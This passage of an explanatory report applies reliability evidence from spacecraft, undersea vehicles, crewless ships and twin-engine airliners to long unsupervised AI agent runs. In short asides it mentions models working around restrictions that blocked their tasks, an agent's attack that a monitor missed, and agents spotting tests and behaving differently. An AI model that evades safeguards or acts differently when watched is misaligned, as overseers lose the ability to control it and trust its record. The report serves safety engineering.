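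The team had designed a 12-hour trial to build confidence, followed by a six-day trial. Two months before the flight, the main mission's managers imposed new limits on using the camera and engine, and the team replaced both trials with a single two-day plan.

The Remote Agent took control on 17 May 1999, shortly after 11 a.m. At 7 the next morning, controllers saw that it had not shut down the probe's ion engine as expected (JPL announcement, reproduced in SpaceDaily, *Bug In Deep Space Infects HAL*, 1999). The executive had stopped working, although the probe itself was healthy. *Formal Analysis of the Remote Agent Before and After Flight* (Havelund, Lowry and colleagues) explains that two of the executive's tasks were each waiting for a signal that only the other could send. This deadlock required very unlikely timing.

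The deadlock had not appeared in over 300 hours of system-level testing. By the formula for zero failures, 300 clean hours are compatible with up to an 18 percent chance of failure in the next 20 hours, so the deadlock would not have been very surprising even if the tests had matched the flight perfectly. The tests did not match the flight, because nobody had anticipated the conditions in which the deadlock occurred.

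Two years earlier, in 1997, Havelund and colleagues had found the same kind of fault with a different method. They examined part of the executive with a model checker, a program that tries every order in which several tasks can take their steps. They needed 12 person-weeks to turn about 3,000 lines of code into a simplified 500-line model, but each check then took at most 20 seconds. The team found five errors.

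1. A monitoring task checks whether anything has changed, finds that nothing has, and prepares to go to sleep.
2. Just before it does, something changes, and a wake-up signal arrives.
3. Because the task is still awake, the signal has no effect. The task then goes to sleep without dealing with the change.

An ordinary test will find this mistake only if the change happens in the tiny gap between the check and the sleep. Havelund and colleagues suggested combining the two steps into a single operation that nothing could interrupt. But the same mistake remained in another part of the code, which they had not modeled, and it stopped the Remote Agent in flight. They later found it there too, without help from the engineers debugging the software.

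Those engineers traced the cause within a day. They wrote a fix but did not send it, because they had little time to test it and thought the deadlock was very unlikely to recur. On Friday the Remote Agent completed a new six-hour plan that covered the remaining 30 percent of the experiment's objectives. The title of JPL's *Remote Agent Experiment Meets All Objectives* (1999) is accurate, but the software never completed its two-day plan. The failure did little harm because ground controllers or the probe's own fault protection could switch the Remote Agent off with a single command.

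### What carries over to AI agents

Operators of AI agents can apply the spacecraft rule that a safe state must last longer than people take to respond. With agents, a response can take weeks or months, as it did with the false murder tip.

A safe state is harder to define for an AI agent than for a spacecraft. A spacecraft in safe mode needs power, a tolerable temperature and a radio link, whatever its mission. An agent has no such standard list, and stopping it halfway through moving a database could do more harm than letting it finish. The operator would have to define a safe state for each job. For an agent managing servers, ordinary software might undo the unfinished change, withdraw the agent's passwords, keep the backups running and alert someone. This software should not depend on the agent's notes, and the agent should have no access to it, since models have often worked around restrictions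 that blocked their tasks.

A safe state is much easier to test than a three-week run. If the operator triggers 59 realistic faults from a variety of saved states and the software contains every one, the operator can be 95 percent confident that it contains at least 95 percent of faults of those kinds. If the same share holds for all failures, the lower bound on the chance of getting through 504 hours without an uncontained failure rises from 22 to 93 percent, although the combined confidence may drop to 90 percent. The run might still end early, with the agent in its safe state.

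The calculation fails if a fault also disables the protection. Spirit's shutdown routine would have passed any test in which the file system still worked. ECSS's rule on independent fault detection matters for AI monitors for the same reason. A monitor that relies on the agent's own account of events is not independent of the agent, which is why Anthropic's monitor missed nearly all of Claude Mythos 5's attack.

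Other parts of spacecraft practice don't carry over well to AI agents. Engineers can read every line of a craft's flight software, and it changes only when they send an update. A model checker could examine the ordinary code that several agents use to share files or wait for each other, but not the choices a language model makes. Readable code doesn't guarantee reliable operation either, since Spirit and the Remote Agent both failed because of faults in code that people could have inspected.

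Successful conjunctions are also weaker evidence for long unsupervised runs than they seem, because a rover has usually worked for months before its first one, with people checking on it almost every day and fixing the problems they found. But the operator's agent would go straight from one-hour tests to three weeks alone.

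## Undersea vehicles, crewless ships and unattended stations

A spacecraft behind the Sun can wait in safe mode until controllers reach it again, but an underwater vehicle that stops beneath an Antarctic ice shelf can't surface, call for help or be retrieved. Its operators have to use earlier, easier missions to decide whether to send it there. One British team published the numbers behind such a decision.

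### The same faults in worse places

The National Oceanography Centre in Southampton builds the Autosub vehicles, which follow a programmed route without a cable. On 16 February 2005, Autosub2 disappeared beneath 250 metres of ice, about 15 kilometres in from the edge of the Fimbulisen ice shelf. Griffiths and Trembanis report in *Eliciting Expert Judgement for the Probability of AUV Loss* that the inquiry into the loss recommended a reliability analysis before future campaigns.

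The next vehicle, Autosub3, had plenty of faults on record but had never been lost. Its record came entirely from open water, where a vehicle that breaks down can usually rise to the surface and wait for a ship. To estimate the risk under ice, the team had to judge how likely each of those faults would have been to cause a loss there. Critics had objected that Griffiths, who previously made such judgements alone, was too close to the development team. Brito, Griffiths and Challenor (2010), in *Risk Analysis for Autonomous Underwater Vehicle Operations in Extreme Environments*, describe the more formal method that followed. For each of 63 faults and incidents, eight experts from outside the centre each estimated the chance that it would lead to the loss of the vehicle in four environments.

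Brito and Griffiths, in *Results of Expert Judgments on the Faults and Risks with Autosub3*, give each expert's average over the 63 faults.

| Environment | Chance that a fault leads to loss, mean of the eight experts | Lowest and highest expert |
|---|---|---|
| Open water | 2% | 0.2% to 7% |
| Coastal water | 3% | 0.3% to 10% |
| Sea ice | 11% | 2% to 28% |
| Ice shelf | 26% | 7% to 39% |

The same faults were about 12 times as likely to end in the loss of the vehicle under an ice shelf as in open water. An AI operator could apply the method to logs of supervised work by asking what would have happened after each small fault if nobody had been there to correct it.

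The experts disagreed widely, partly because they imagined different situations. For example, when they considered a loss of the vehicle's internal network near a coast, some assumed that the vehicle would drift onto a beach and others that it would hit rocks (Brito and Chang, 2018, *On the Reliability of Experts’ Assessments for Autonomous Underwater Vehicle Risk*). The team sorted the experts into optimists and pessimists and built a separate risk model from each group, rather than averaging all their views.

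### A survival curve over distance

The team turned the judgements into a Kaplan-Meier curve, using a method that Edward Kaplan and Paul Meier published in 1958. Medical researchers use it to estimate how long patients survive when some leave the study early. Each death multiplies the estimated chance of survival by 1 − 1/n, where n is the number of patients still under observation. A patient who leaves alive reduces n from then on but doesn't count as a death.

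For Autosub3, the team used distance instead of time and counted each fault as a fraction of a death. If a fault had a chance p of causing a loss, and n missions had got at least that far, the curve drops at that point by a factor of

1 − p/n

In an invented example, a vehicle has made five missions, of 10, 20, 40, 60 and 100 km, and two of them had a fault. Experts give the first fault a 50 percent chance of causing the loss of the vehicle under an ice shelf and a 2 percent chance in open water. For the second fault, their estimates are 30 percent and 1 percent.

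| Distance | Missions that got this far | Fault | Survival under an ice shelf | Survival in open water |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 km | 5 | none | 100% | 100% |
| 20 km | 4 | first | 87.5% | 99.5% |
| 40 km | 3 | none | 87.5% | 99.5% |
| 60 km | 2 | second | 74.4% | 99.0% |
| 100 km | 1 | none | 74.4% | 99.0% |

The second fault was less dangerous than the first, but it lowers the ice-shelf curve by slightly more because only two missions had gone that far. Beyond 60 km, the curve is based on a single mission. Records of AI agents have the same weakness because few runs reach a third week.

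The optimists' actual survival curve for an ice shelf fell by about ten percentage points over the first 30 km and by only about two over the next 70. This suggested running the vehicle for its first 30 km where a ship can recover it. If nothing goes wrong, its chance of surviving the next 70 km under the ice is about 98 percent.

Such a monitored stretch helps only if the hazard rate falls with distance. With a constant hazard rate, a vehicle that has just completed 30 km is no safer than one that has just started. In 2009 the team fitted a Weibull curve to its updated data and found a shape parameter of 0.57, which means the hazard falls steeply. As with METR's tasks, a mixture could explain this, for instance if some missions began with a badly prepared vehicle. The monitored stretch would still help in that case, because it would expose most of the badly prepared vehicles.

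### Pine Island Glacier, 2009

Scientists wanted to send the undersea vehicle Autosub3 under the floating part of Pine Island Glacier in Antarctica to learn how warm water was melting it. They drew up four plans, depending on how much they could do and whether sea ice blocked the way. For each plan, the centre's director set the highest acceptable chance of losing the vehicle.

| Plan | Highest acceptable risk | Predicted risk at first, optimists to pessimists | Monitored distance before each mission |
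|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum, no sea ice | 10% | 26% to 56% | 28 km |
| Minimum, with sea ice | 17% | 40% to 81% | 33 km |
| Full, no sea ice | 20% | 53% to 86% | 43 km |
| Full, with sea ice | 23% | 64% to 96% | 48 km |

Every plan was far too risky at first. Engineers then redesigned a faulty actuator, and the team removed the faults from that mission from its data and added the monitored distances. *Eliciting Expert Judgment on the Probability of Loss of an AUV* (Brito, Griffiths and Trembranis, 2008) gives final risks of 10, 17, 20 and 23 percent, which exactly match the director's limits.

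The match is less reassuring than it looks because the calculation assumed that Autosub3 would go on to complete ten fault-free 5 km missions, and that each success would make it more reliable. Brito and Chang later noted that the decision to go ahead also relied on the optimists' model. Trials in June 2008 produced four more faults, and the centre's own experts gave one of them a 67 percent chance of causing a loss under an ice shelf.

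When the ship arrived in January 2009, there was no sea ice. After a test, Autosub3 made three missions that each went 30 km under the glacier and back. The fourth was meant to go 60 km in, but the vehicle's collision avoidance failed and it hit the ice at 55 km. It was damaged but returned to open water.

The damage was easy to repair, but the team had to decide whether to continue. Three of the centre's experts estimated a 58 percent chance that such an incident would cause a loss, and the team added this to the model. Brito and Griffiths report a risk of about 5 percent per mission, and 9 percent across the two, for two more missions of about 100 km under the ice, each after 48 monitored kilometres. Their published curve gives those figures only if the 48 km count as part of the 100. If the 100 km come after the monitored stretch, the same curve gives 8 percent per mission and about 15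 percent across the two.

The director approved the missions and both succeeded. In total, Autosub3 travelled 510 km under the glacier.

The vehicle's survival is weak evidence about the quality of the forecast, since a vehicle with a 20 percent risk of loss comes back four times out of five. The collision is more informative, because the experts had judged only faults that had already happened, and a record from open water can't include a collision with an ice shelf. A monitored stretch in open water couldn't have exposed the problem either. Judging the faults in an agent's supervised tests would likewise leave out any fault that only a long run can cause.

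Even a longer record under ice does not remove the danger. In 2022 Ran, a vehicle belonging to the University of Gothenburg, travelled over 1,000 km beneath the Dotson Ice Shelf in West Antarctica. Its operators returned it to the same ice shelf in January 2024, where it completed one dive and then disappeared under the ice. By the formula for zero failures, 1,000 km without a loss is compatible with a risk of loss as high as 26 percent over the next 100 km, so the disappearance does not necessarily mean that anything had changed.

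### Checking the experts against the record

Few people have compared such expert forecasts with what happened later. Brito and Chang did so for Nereid-UI, a vehicle from the Woods Hole Oceanographic Institution in the United States that can work under ice either connected by a thin optical fibre or on its own. The vehicle was new and had no fault history, so in June 2012 five experts estimated the chances of 113 possible failures from its design. Fault trees, diagrams of how smaller failures combine into larger ones, were used to convert these estimates into the risk of losing the vehicle during 20 hours under ice. The median estimate was 55 percent for the optimists and 91 percent for the pessimists.

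Most dives were much shorter, so Brito and Chang converted the estimates to five hours by assuming a constant hazard rate. The optimists' estimates then implied an 18 percent risk per dive, or about 13 successes in 16 dives. The pessimists' implied a 45 percent risk, or about nine successes.

Nereid-UI made 16 dives between 2014 and 2016. The team launched and recovered it successfully in 15, and a software setting aborted the other at the start. Brito and Chang nevertheless concluded that the pessimists' model fitted the record but not the optimists'.

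Their conclusion rests on a mistake. They calculated the chance of getting exactly 15 successes in 16 dives when each dive has a 15-in-16 chance of success, which is 38 percent. They then multiplied this by 16 and treated the result, six, as the number of successful dives. The actual number was 15, which is closer to the optimists' 13 than to the pessimists' nine. The chance of at least 15 successes would be 19 percent if the optimists were right about five-hour dives, but only about one in 1,000 if the pessimists were right.

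Nine of the dives lasted about two hours or less, which made success more likely. Even allowing for this, the pessimists' model fits the results poorly. Over the dives' total of about 55 hours, it gives about a 0.1 percent chance of no loss, compared with 11 percent for the optimists' model.

Even so, the record doesn't show that the optimists were right about ice, because several dives only tested launch and recovery, whereas the experts had estimated the risk of travelling under ice. The safest conclusion is that both groups overestimated the risk of the dives that took place, and that nobody has yet checked their forecasts for the harder ones. The reason to use the pessimists' estimates for early missions in a dangerous place has to be the cost of losing the vehicle.

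### A test as long as the mission

The US Navy planned a Large Unmanned Surface Vessel, a crewless ship over 60 metres long that would carry extra missiles for the fleet. Ships normally have people near the engines to change filters, stop leaks and restart pumps. In the defence authorisation act for 2021, Congress required engines for the new ship to run for 720 hours, or 30 days, before the programme could enter formal development.

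NAVSEA's *U.S. Navy Achieves Significant Engine Testing Milestones for Large Unmanned Surface Vessel* (2024) says the engines had to run continuously for 30 days, and nobody could touch the equipment, even for routine maintenance. An engine passed only if it had no problem that would have needed maintenance during that time. The Navy's earlier notice to industry, reposted by SAM Daily (2021), also asked for at least 720 hours with no mission failures and no operator intervention.

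Each engine could have installation faults before the timed run, so the first test began with 100 hours of pre-testing, according to NAVSEA. Like Autosub3's monitored distance, this pre-testing exposes early faults while people can still fix them.

Six engine systems passed.

| Team that ran the test | Engine |
|---|---|
| Bollinger and Carter Machinery | Caterpillar 3512C |
| Fincantieri Marinette Marine and Carter Machinery | Caterpillar 3516 |
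| Gibbs & Cox and Southwest Research Institute | Cummins QSK95, with an ABB generator |
| Huntington Ingalls and the US Coast Guard | MTU 20V 4000 M93L |
| L3Harris | Cummins QSK60 and a QSM11 generator |
| Precise Power Systems, for Austal USA | MTU 8V4000M24S |

The first engine passed its trial in December 2023. NAVSEA's *U.S. Navy Completes Final Testing Milestone for Unmanned Surface Vessel Program* (2024) announced a year later that the last had passed. According to the announcement, the trials showed that the engines were mature enough to power a crewless ship for 30 days without maintenance.

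Each test lasted as long as the mission, so nobody had to assume how the hazard rate changes after the first hour. An oil filter that clogs on day 20 of the mission would also have clogged during the test.

Judged only by failure-free hours, though, one clean test shows with 95 percent confidence only that the chance of completing another 720 hours is at least 5 percent. The six passes can't simply be added together, because they involved different engines. Even if all six had been the same model, that minimum would have been about 61 percent. The Navy's confidence must therefore also rest on what engineers already know about how diesel engines wear.

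The number of attempts each team made also matters, because a pass means less if a team can start again after a failure. An engine with an even chance of lasting 30 days has a 75 percent chance of passing at least once in two attempts. The last 30-day test took place between 19 June and 5 September 2024, a period of 78 days. NAVSEA gives no reason for the extra time, which preparation alone could explain. The published list also contains only passes. Fairbanks Morse Defense had a contract to test another engine, starting in the third quarter of 2023, according to MarineLink's *FMD's New High-speed Engine to be Tested for US Navy’s LUSV Platform* (2023), but that engine is not among the six.

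### What the engines did not have to do

All the tests took place on land, at sites including San Antonio, Texas, and Tooele, Utah, so the engines did not roll with the waves or draw in salt spray. The trials also left out most of the ship. Nobody ran a 30-day test of whether its navigation software could avoid other vessels, its cameras would stay clean, or its radio links would hold.

A separate clause, U.S. Congress' *FY2021 NDAA, Division A, Title II, Section 227* (2021), lists navigation, vessel control and the avoidance of other ships among the critical subsystems, alongside the engines. The Navy had to certify that these subsystems had been demonstrated in a realistic form before it bought a ship with research funds, but the clause doesn't say how long any demonstration must last. So a month-long test was required only for the engines, which engineers understood best, and not for the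 navigation, control and avoidance systems, which were the newest part of the ship.

The negotiated text of the 2026 defence act goes further than earlier legislation. It would bar the Navy from signing a construction contract for a medium or large crewless ship unless the contract requires a 720-hour demonstration of key systems without maintenance or repair. The Navy could not accept delivery until the demonstration succeeded, according to Defense-Aerospace's *Congress Wants Navy Drone Ships Built With No Crew Option* (2025). The act became law on 18 December 2025, according to U.S. Congress' *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* (2025).

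In *Maritime Unmanned Surface Vessels*, their April 2026 statement to a Senate subcommittee, Gassler and Trinque (2026) said that the Navy had cancelled a competition to develop a new class of crewless ship and would instead buy vessels from companies that succeed in demonstrations at sea. The statement doesn't give the length of these demonstrations, and a month at sea would provide very different evidence from a weekend.

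Whole ships are still far from matching the engines' record, as the voyages of Defiant show. DARPA, the US military's research agency, had this 55-metre vessel built with no room for people. DARPA's *NOMARS At-Sea Demo* (2025) describes it as designed for up to a year at sea without human intervention. Its first ocean voyage, in September 2025, covered 1,100 nautical miles in five days. It sailed another 1,000 miles that month, then spent the winter in port while engineers worked to make it more reliable. In March 2026 it was in acceptance trials for new versions of its navigation and machinery software. By November, MarineLink's *Arc to Supply Power Management, Electrical Systems for USV Defiant* (2026) gave its endurance as up to 90 days and reported that the ship would get a new electrical system able to isolate and repair its own faults.

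Defiant's engineers learned what to fix from five days at sea, much as Curiosity's controllers learned from daily contact before a solar conjunction. But each change to the software or power system makes earlier tests weaker evidence of how the ship will perform, as a new model version does for an AI agent.

### Time to criticality

NASA wanted Gateway, a small space station that was to orbit the Moon, to be able to operate for up to 21 days (504 hours) without support from the ground, even if something broke during that time. This is exactly the same length as the operator's period. Astronauts would have visited Gateway for only a few weeks at a time, and it would have had to run on its own for the rest of the year.

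Engineers can't prepare a station equally well for every fault, so they sort faults by time to criticality, which is how long a fault takes to cause serious, lasting harm if nothing is done about it. Controllers who can respond within a day can deal with any fault that takes longer than that to become critical. But if the station may be alone for three weeks, its software must deal with every fault that would become critical in that time, or at least slow the fault down until contact resumes.

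The same sorting works for an agent that manages servers. A runaway process might fill a disk in six hours, while an expiring security certificate might cut off customers in 12 days. If an engineer checks every evening, only the disk problem needs an automatic response, but in an unsupervised three-week run both problems do. Some mistakes, such as sending a confidential file to the wrong person, have a time to criticality of zero. Even an immediate response can't repair these, so the operator has to prevent them.

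Gateway's designers divided fault handling into layers. Each piece of equipment would handle its own simple faults, a manager in each module would handle faults involving more than one piece of equipment, and a station-wide manager would step in when a module could not handle a fault itself. The station-wide manager would also decide what to switch off when, for example, a damaged solar panel left too little power for everything.

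Layers make testing harder, because a fault in one can set off responses in the others. NASA engineers proposed checking the design with assume-guarantee contracts. Each contract formally states what a component needs from the rest of the station and what it guarantees if those needs are met. A power unit might guarantee a steady voltage as long as the total load stays below a limit, and the station manager might guarantee to bring an excessive load below that limit within ten seconds. If the unit can tolerate an overload for only five seconds, the contracts conflict, and a program can detect this before anyone builds the hardware.

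Such a check covers combinations of faults that no test schedule could reach, but its result holds only if every component behaves as specified. Like model checking, it could cover the software around a language model but not the model's own choices.

Gateway has not launched, so it has produced no evidence about how well any of this works in flight. In March 2026 NASA said it would pause the station in its current form and focus on a base on the Moon's surface.

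### A winter at Dome A

Some machines on Earth have already worked for months with nobody there. In January 2008, a Chinese expedition installed PLATO, a robotic observatory built at the University of New South Wales, at Dome A, the highest part of the East Antarctic ice sheet. It was meant to test how good the site was for astronomy. People could reach it only in summer, so it had to generate its own heat and power through the polar night. It had solar panels for the summer and a bank of small diesel engines, so that the station could keep running if one engine broke down.

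PLATO ran for 204 days in its first year, almost ten times as long as the operator's run, and then stopped in August. Nobody could repair it until an expedition returned the following January. By the middle of 2010, it had run for more than 730 of roughly 900 days, and that one winter breakdown had caused most of the lost time.

Nobody was on site for most of those days, but engineers in Australia could read PLATO's measurements and send it commands through two satellite modems, so it was not unsupervised in the sense used for agents. Its 204 days are evidence that equipment can go that long without repairs by hand, but much weaker evidence of how long its software could have run without anyone watching.

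The harm from PLATO's failure was also limited to the five months of measurements that astronomers lost while it was silent. An agent with access to servers or a bank account could do far more damage in five months if it kept working after something went wrong than if it stopped.

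## Building an argument for a longer unsupervised run

A clean test record, a successful pilot run and a well-tested safe state each give the operator only part of the evidence needed to justify a longer unsupervised run. Engineers in several industries combine such evidence in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. British law has required offshore oil operators to write safety cases since the early 1990s, after a fire on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people.

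### The claim and its parts

A safety case starts with a claim that could turn out to be false. The server operator might claim that this version of the agent, with these tools and permissions, can manage these servers unsupervised for 504 hours with at most a 5 percent chance of irreversible harm. The claim is limited to this version and these tools because a new model or tool would undermine much of the evidence. It limits the chance of irreversible harm rather than of any failure because an agent will almost certainly make some mistakes in three weeks.

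Each of the five assumptions then becomes a sub-claim with its own evidence.

| Assumption | Sub-claim for this run | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The tests resemble the work | The tests include the jobs, faults and impossible requests that these servers produce | A comparison of the tests with logs of supervised work |
| The hazard rate does not rise | The agent is no more likely to fail in hour 504 than in hour one | Tests from saved states, and full-length runs |
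| Nothing harmful accumulates | Files, notes and stored rules stay within set limits | Daily readings from pilot runs, projected to day 21 |
| The system behaves the same when tested | The agent acts the same way whether or not it thinks the work is real | Replays of real work, checked against what the agent did at the time |
| Something other than a person can contain a failure | Ordinary software catches a stated share of failures and holds a safe state until someone returns | Planted faults, triggered early and late in a run |

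A strong result for one sub-claim doesn't make up for a weak result for another. Similarly, Rabanser and colleagues left safety out of their overall reliability score because an agent that behaves safely 99 percent of the time and causes a catastrophe the other 1 percent could still get a good average. Doubts also add up, so if the operator is 95 percent confident in each of the five sub-claims, confidence in all five together could be as low as 75 percent.

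Britain's nuclear regulator asks for separate arguments that a system's makers worked to a high standard and that independent checks, including statistical tests, support their claims. Western civil aviation regulators accept the first argument alone for software. *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) considers the nuclear approach more realistic and notes that machine learning undermines the established ways of verifying software. The operator of an AI agent therefore has to rely more on the second argument, using evidence from testing and observed operation.

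### Letting the record grow

Many organisations start a new system on a small scale and expand if nothing goes wrong. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2021), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation*, worked out how much confidence safe early operation justifies, using self-driving vehicles as their example.

Their method needs a prior, but a much simpler one than a full distribution of failure rates. The assessor states only P, the probability that the system is free of the failure in question. This is the probability of perfection that Littlewood and Strigini had proposed. If the system isn't free of the failure, it has some unknown rate λ. After T clean hours, the chance of s more clean hours is

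(P + (1 − P) × e^(−λ(T + s))) / (P + (1 − P) × e^(−λT))

The assessor then uses the λ that makes this chance smallest. A very high rate would probably have caused a failure in the first T hours, and a very low one would add little risk over the next s, so the worst rate lies in between.

For the operator, T is 1,000 and s is 504. Suppose P is 72 percent. The worst rate is then about one failure per 1,100 hours, and an agent failing at that rate has a 40 percent chance of passing all the tests. A clean record raises the probability that the agent is free of the failure from 72 to 86 percent. In the other 14 percent of cases, the agent has about a 37 percent chance of failing during the run. Multiplying these probabilities gives a 5 percent risk, so the chance of a clean run is at least 95 percent.

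| Prior probability that the agent is free of the failure | Lowest chance of a clean 504-hour run after 1,000 clean hours |
|---|---|
| 10% | 64% |
| 50% | 89% |
| 72% | 95% |
| 90% | 98% |
| 93.5% | 99% |

With the same 72 percent prior, each new stretch can be half as long as the whole record so far. After 1,000 clean hours, the operator could allow 500 more, then 750, then 1,125, each with at most a 5 percent risk when it starts. At the outset, the chance of completing all three without a failure is at least 87 percent. However long the operator continues, the total risk never exceeds 28 percent, the prior probability that the agent has the fault.

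The 72 percent figure needs justification. Like any probability of perfection, it is credible only for a narrow failure, such as the agent deleting backups that ordinary software keeps out of its reach. Bishop and colleagues draw a similar contrast between private cars on public roads, where confidence is hard to build, and vehicles that do well-understood work in protected places, such as driverless metro trains.

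The formula also assumes a constant failure rate, which a thousand one-hour tests can't establish. The operator can avoid this assumption by counting whole runs instead of hours. Two clean three-week runs under supervision give almost the same ratio of past to future operation as the 1,000 hours, so a 72 percent prior again leads to about 95 percent. This result covers the third week of an unsupervised run because the supervised runs also lasted three weeks.

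The need to work up to those pilot runs is a reason to lengthen runs gradually, from an hour to a day and then a week, with someone watching the first few at each new length. With the Patriot, the first watched run of over 20 hours could have revealed the clock error.

All copies also share the permitted operating time, so ten copies running at once use up 500 hours in 50. Bishop and colleagues therefore advise anyone expanding a fleet to control how fast it grows.

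### Twin-engine airliners far from an airport

The best-known example of extension by stages comes from aviation. If a twin-engine airliner loses an engine over an ocean, it has to reach an airport with the remaining one. From 1953, US rules generally required such aircraft to stay within 60 minutes of a suitable airport, measured at their one-engine speed.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) began allowing flights up to 120 minutes from an airport in 1985 and up to 180 minutes in 1988. It normally expected an airline to fly at the 120-minute limit for a year before moving to 180. Under rules issued in 2007, an airline needs at least two years of experience at 180 minutes or more, including one year at 240, before it can go beyond 240. European regulators have approved the Airbus A350 for up to 370 minutes.

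The aircraft and engine must also have a good enough record, normally based on at least 250,000 hours of engine operation across the world's fleet. The limit on engine shutdowns in flight gets stricter as the permitted distance grows.

| Permitted flying time from an airport | Highest shutdown rate per 1,000 engine hours | Chance that the second engine also stops during the longest diversion |
|---|---|---|
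| 120 minutes | 0.05 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 180 minutes | 0.02 | 1 in 17,000 |
| 240 minutes | 0.01 | 1 in 25,000 |

The last column is the shutdown rate multiplied by the length of the diversion, assuming that the engines fail independently. The operator could likewise require a lower rate of harmful failure before allowing a longer run. To keep engine failures independent, airlines avoid having the same mechanic do the same job on both engines in one visit, because one mistake could then stop both. Copies of one AI model aren't separated in this way, so a single flaw could make them all fail.

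These rules count every engine shutdown, even when the aircraft lands safely. An agent's operator can likewise count failures that safeguards caught, since these occur more often than harmful ones and reveal a worsening agent sooner. However, an agent's mistake, unlike a stopped engine, may go unnoticed for weeks.

### The Boeing 777's early approval

Boeing wanted airlines to fly the 777 across oceans from the start, without first building up a record in service. In May 1995, days before its first commercial flight, the FAA approved it for routes up to 180 minutes from an airport when flying on one engine. First, Boeing had to show that the design dealt with the causes of shutdowns and other faults on earlier aircraft. Tests included running an engine through 3,000 simulated flights on the ground and putting a test aircraft through 1,000 flights like those of an airline. Test crews also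 flew for 180 minutes on one engine.

Boeing's tests could not have demonstrated the required shutdown rate of 0.02 per 1,000 hours by themselves. That would have taken 150,000 failure-free hours. The AI operator happens to need the same rate for a 99 percent chance of finishing the three-week run, so it would need the same amount of testing. Boeing's tests covered much less time but concentrated on the starts, stops and changes of power that wear engines out. The rest of the argument relied on design, experience with related engines and the second engine.

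European regulators were more cautious. They limited the 777 to 120 minutes at first and expected airlines to fly at that limit for a year before moving to 180 minutes.

An AI operator can copy part of Boeing's approach by testing a new agent on each known cause of failure in earlier agents, such as impossible tasks and summaries that omit a rule. But while engineers understand why metal parts crack and can identify which parts of a new engine face the same stress, nobody can yet predict with similar confidence which faults of an old model a new one will share.

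### Evidence that expires

An engine type can stay in service for decades, while developers replace AI models within months. A popular model can accumulate 250,000 hours of use quickly, since 10,000 agents would need only 25 hours each. Calendar time is the tighter limit, because a model that remains current for four months has time for only five three-week runs in a row. Two supervised pilots of that length would take up more than a third of the model's useful life.

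Evidence gathered before a change keeps some of its value afterward. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) calculates how much for a self-driving vehicle that moves to a new setting. In its example, adverse scenarios are less common in the new setting. If the assessor is 90 percent confident that the vehicle is no worse off there, 1,000 failure-free scenarios in the old setting can stand in for about 120 in the new one.

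If hours from the old AI model counted toward a new one at the same rate, the operator's 1,000 hours would count as 120, and the zero-failure formula would give almost no guarantee for a three-week run. The right rate may be even lower, because retraining changes the system itself rather than its surroundings. Evidence about the ordinary software around the model stays valid longer. If the block on deleting backups works for any model that uses the account, engineers don't have to test it from scratch again, although a more capable model may find a way around it.

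### Doubt about the argument itself

A safety case can also be wrong in ways its authors did not consider. In *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt*, Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini cite the Boeing 737 MAX and the Fukushima nuclear plant, whose safety assessments before operation proved badly mistaken.

Strigini (2025) illustrates the effect with invented figures. Suppose 90 percent of newly certified airliner models have at most a one-in-ten-million chance of an accident per flight, and the other 10 percent have a one-in-100 chance. A passenger who boards a new model knowing nothing else about it faces a risk of about one in 1,000. Nearly all of that risk comes from the possibility that the certification was wrong. The risk then falls gradually as the model completes safe flights without surprises.

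Suppose a safety case puts the risk of serious harm at 1 percent, but there is a 10 percent chance that the case is unsound and the risk is actually 50 percent. The overall risk is then 5.9 percent. Halving the calculated 1 percent would reduce the overall risk by less than half a percentage point, while halving the chance that the case is unsound would reduce it by about two and a half points. The operator would therefore gain more by having an outsider look for mistakes in the case than by running more tests of the same kind.

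### Reaching week three early

Full-length pilots are slow. One way to reach late states sooner is to start short tests from the saved states of a pilot run. With hourly saves, passing a one-hour test from each of the 504 states is roughly equivalent to one clean full-length run. Passing 1,000 tests spread evenly over the saved states gives a guaranteed chance of finishing the run of about 22 percent. This is the same as with 1,000 fresh starts, but it doesn't assume a constant hazard rate.

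The first pilot still takes three weeks, but the tests can then run side by side. A 90 percent guarantee needs about 14,300 test hours, which 100 machines could complete in six days. But all the tests inherit the history of one pilot, or of a few. If no pilot wrote a false note or lost a rule, no test will start with either problem. A one-hour test will also miss a mistake that causes no harm until two days later. A restored copy may contain dates that no longer match the outside world, which could reveal to the agent that it is being tested.

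Planting memories is much faster, because a tester can write a false or outdated note in minutes, such as a server address that was correct on day two but belongs to another machine by day 20. The tester then measures how often the agent acts on the note and how much damage results, and also has to count how often such notes arise in pilot runs. If a three-week pilot produces ten outdated notes, and the agent does harm in 5 percent of tests with such notes, the expected number of harmful acts in a run is 0.5, and the chance of at least one is about 39 percent. A count from a single pilot is very uncertain, and agents may treat planted notes differently from their own.

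The operator can also run many copies of the system at once, each for the full planned period. This option is the closest to the US Navy's 720-hour engine tests. Even to show with 95 percent confidence that a run has at least a 90 percent chance of success, 29 copies must all finish without a failure. Each copy needs its own servers, realistic users and someone to check the results. A single fault can also affect many copies, because they run the same model over the same dates.

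The usual calculation does not account for this dependence. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) found that, after many clean tests, assuming independence can give the most optimistic answer compatible with the assessor's prior beliefs. If the assessor allows for dependence, a very long clean record can reduce confidence, because it may mean only that the tests resemble one another. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) shows that this reversal does not occur when the assessor believes the system may be completely free of faults, as with a simple nuclear protection system. This is another reason to argue separately about narrow harms that simple software can rule out.

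### What containment changes

An operator can accept more failures if something makes most of them harmless. If safeguards catch a fraction d of failures in time, the rate of harmful failures is

λ × (1 − d)

With the operator's upper limit of 0.003 failures per hour, this gives the following guarantees.

| Fraction of failures contained (d) | Highest rate of harmful failure per hour | Guaranteed chance of no harmful failure in 504 hours |
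|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.003 | 22% |
| 0.9 | 0.0003 | 86% |
| 0.99 | 0.00003 | 98.5% |

Testing alone would require about 100,000 failure-free hours to reach 98.5 percent. The table assumes that the agent continues working after each contained failure. If it instead enters a safe state at the first contained failure, the guarantees rise to about 92 and 99 percent. However, at the highest failure rate, over three-quarters of runs would end early.

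The operator has to show that d is that high by planting faults, as in the test of a safe state. At 95 percent confidence, showing that d is at least 0.9 takes 29 planted faults without a miss, and showing that it is at least 0.99 takes 299. This is far less work than 100,000 hours of testing, although the combined confidence may again be only 90 percent.

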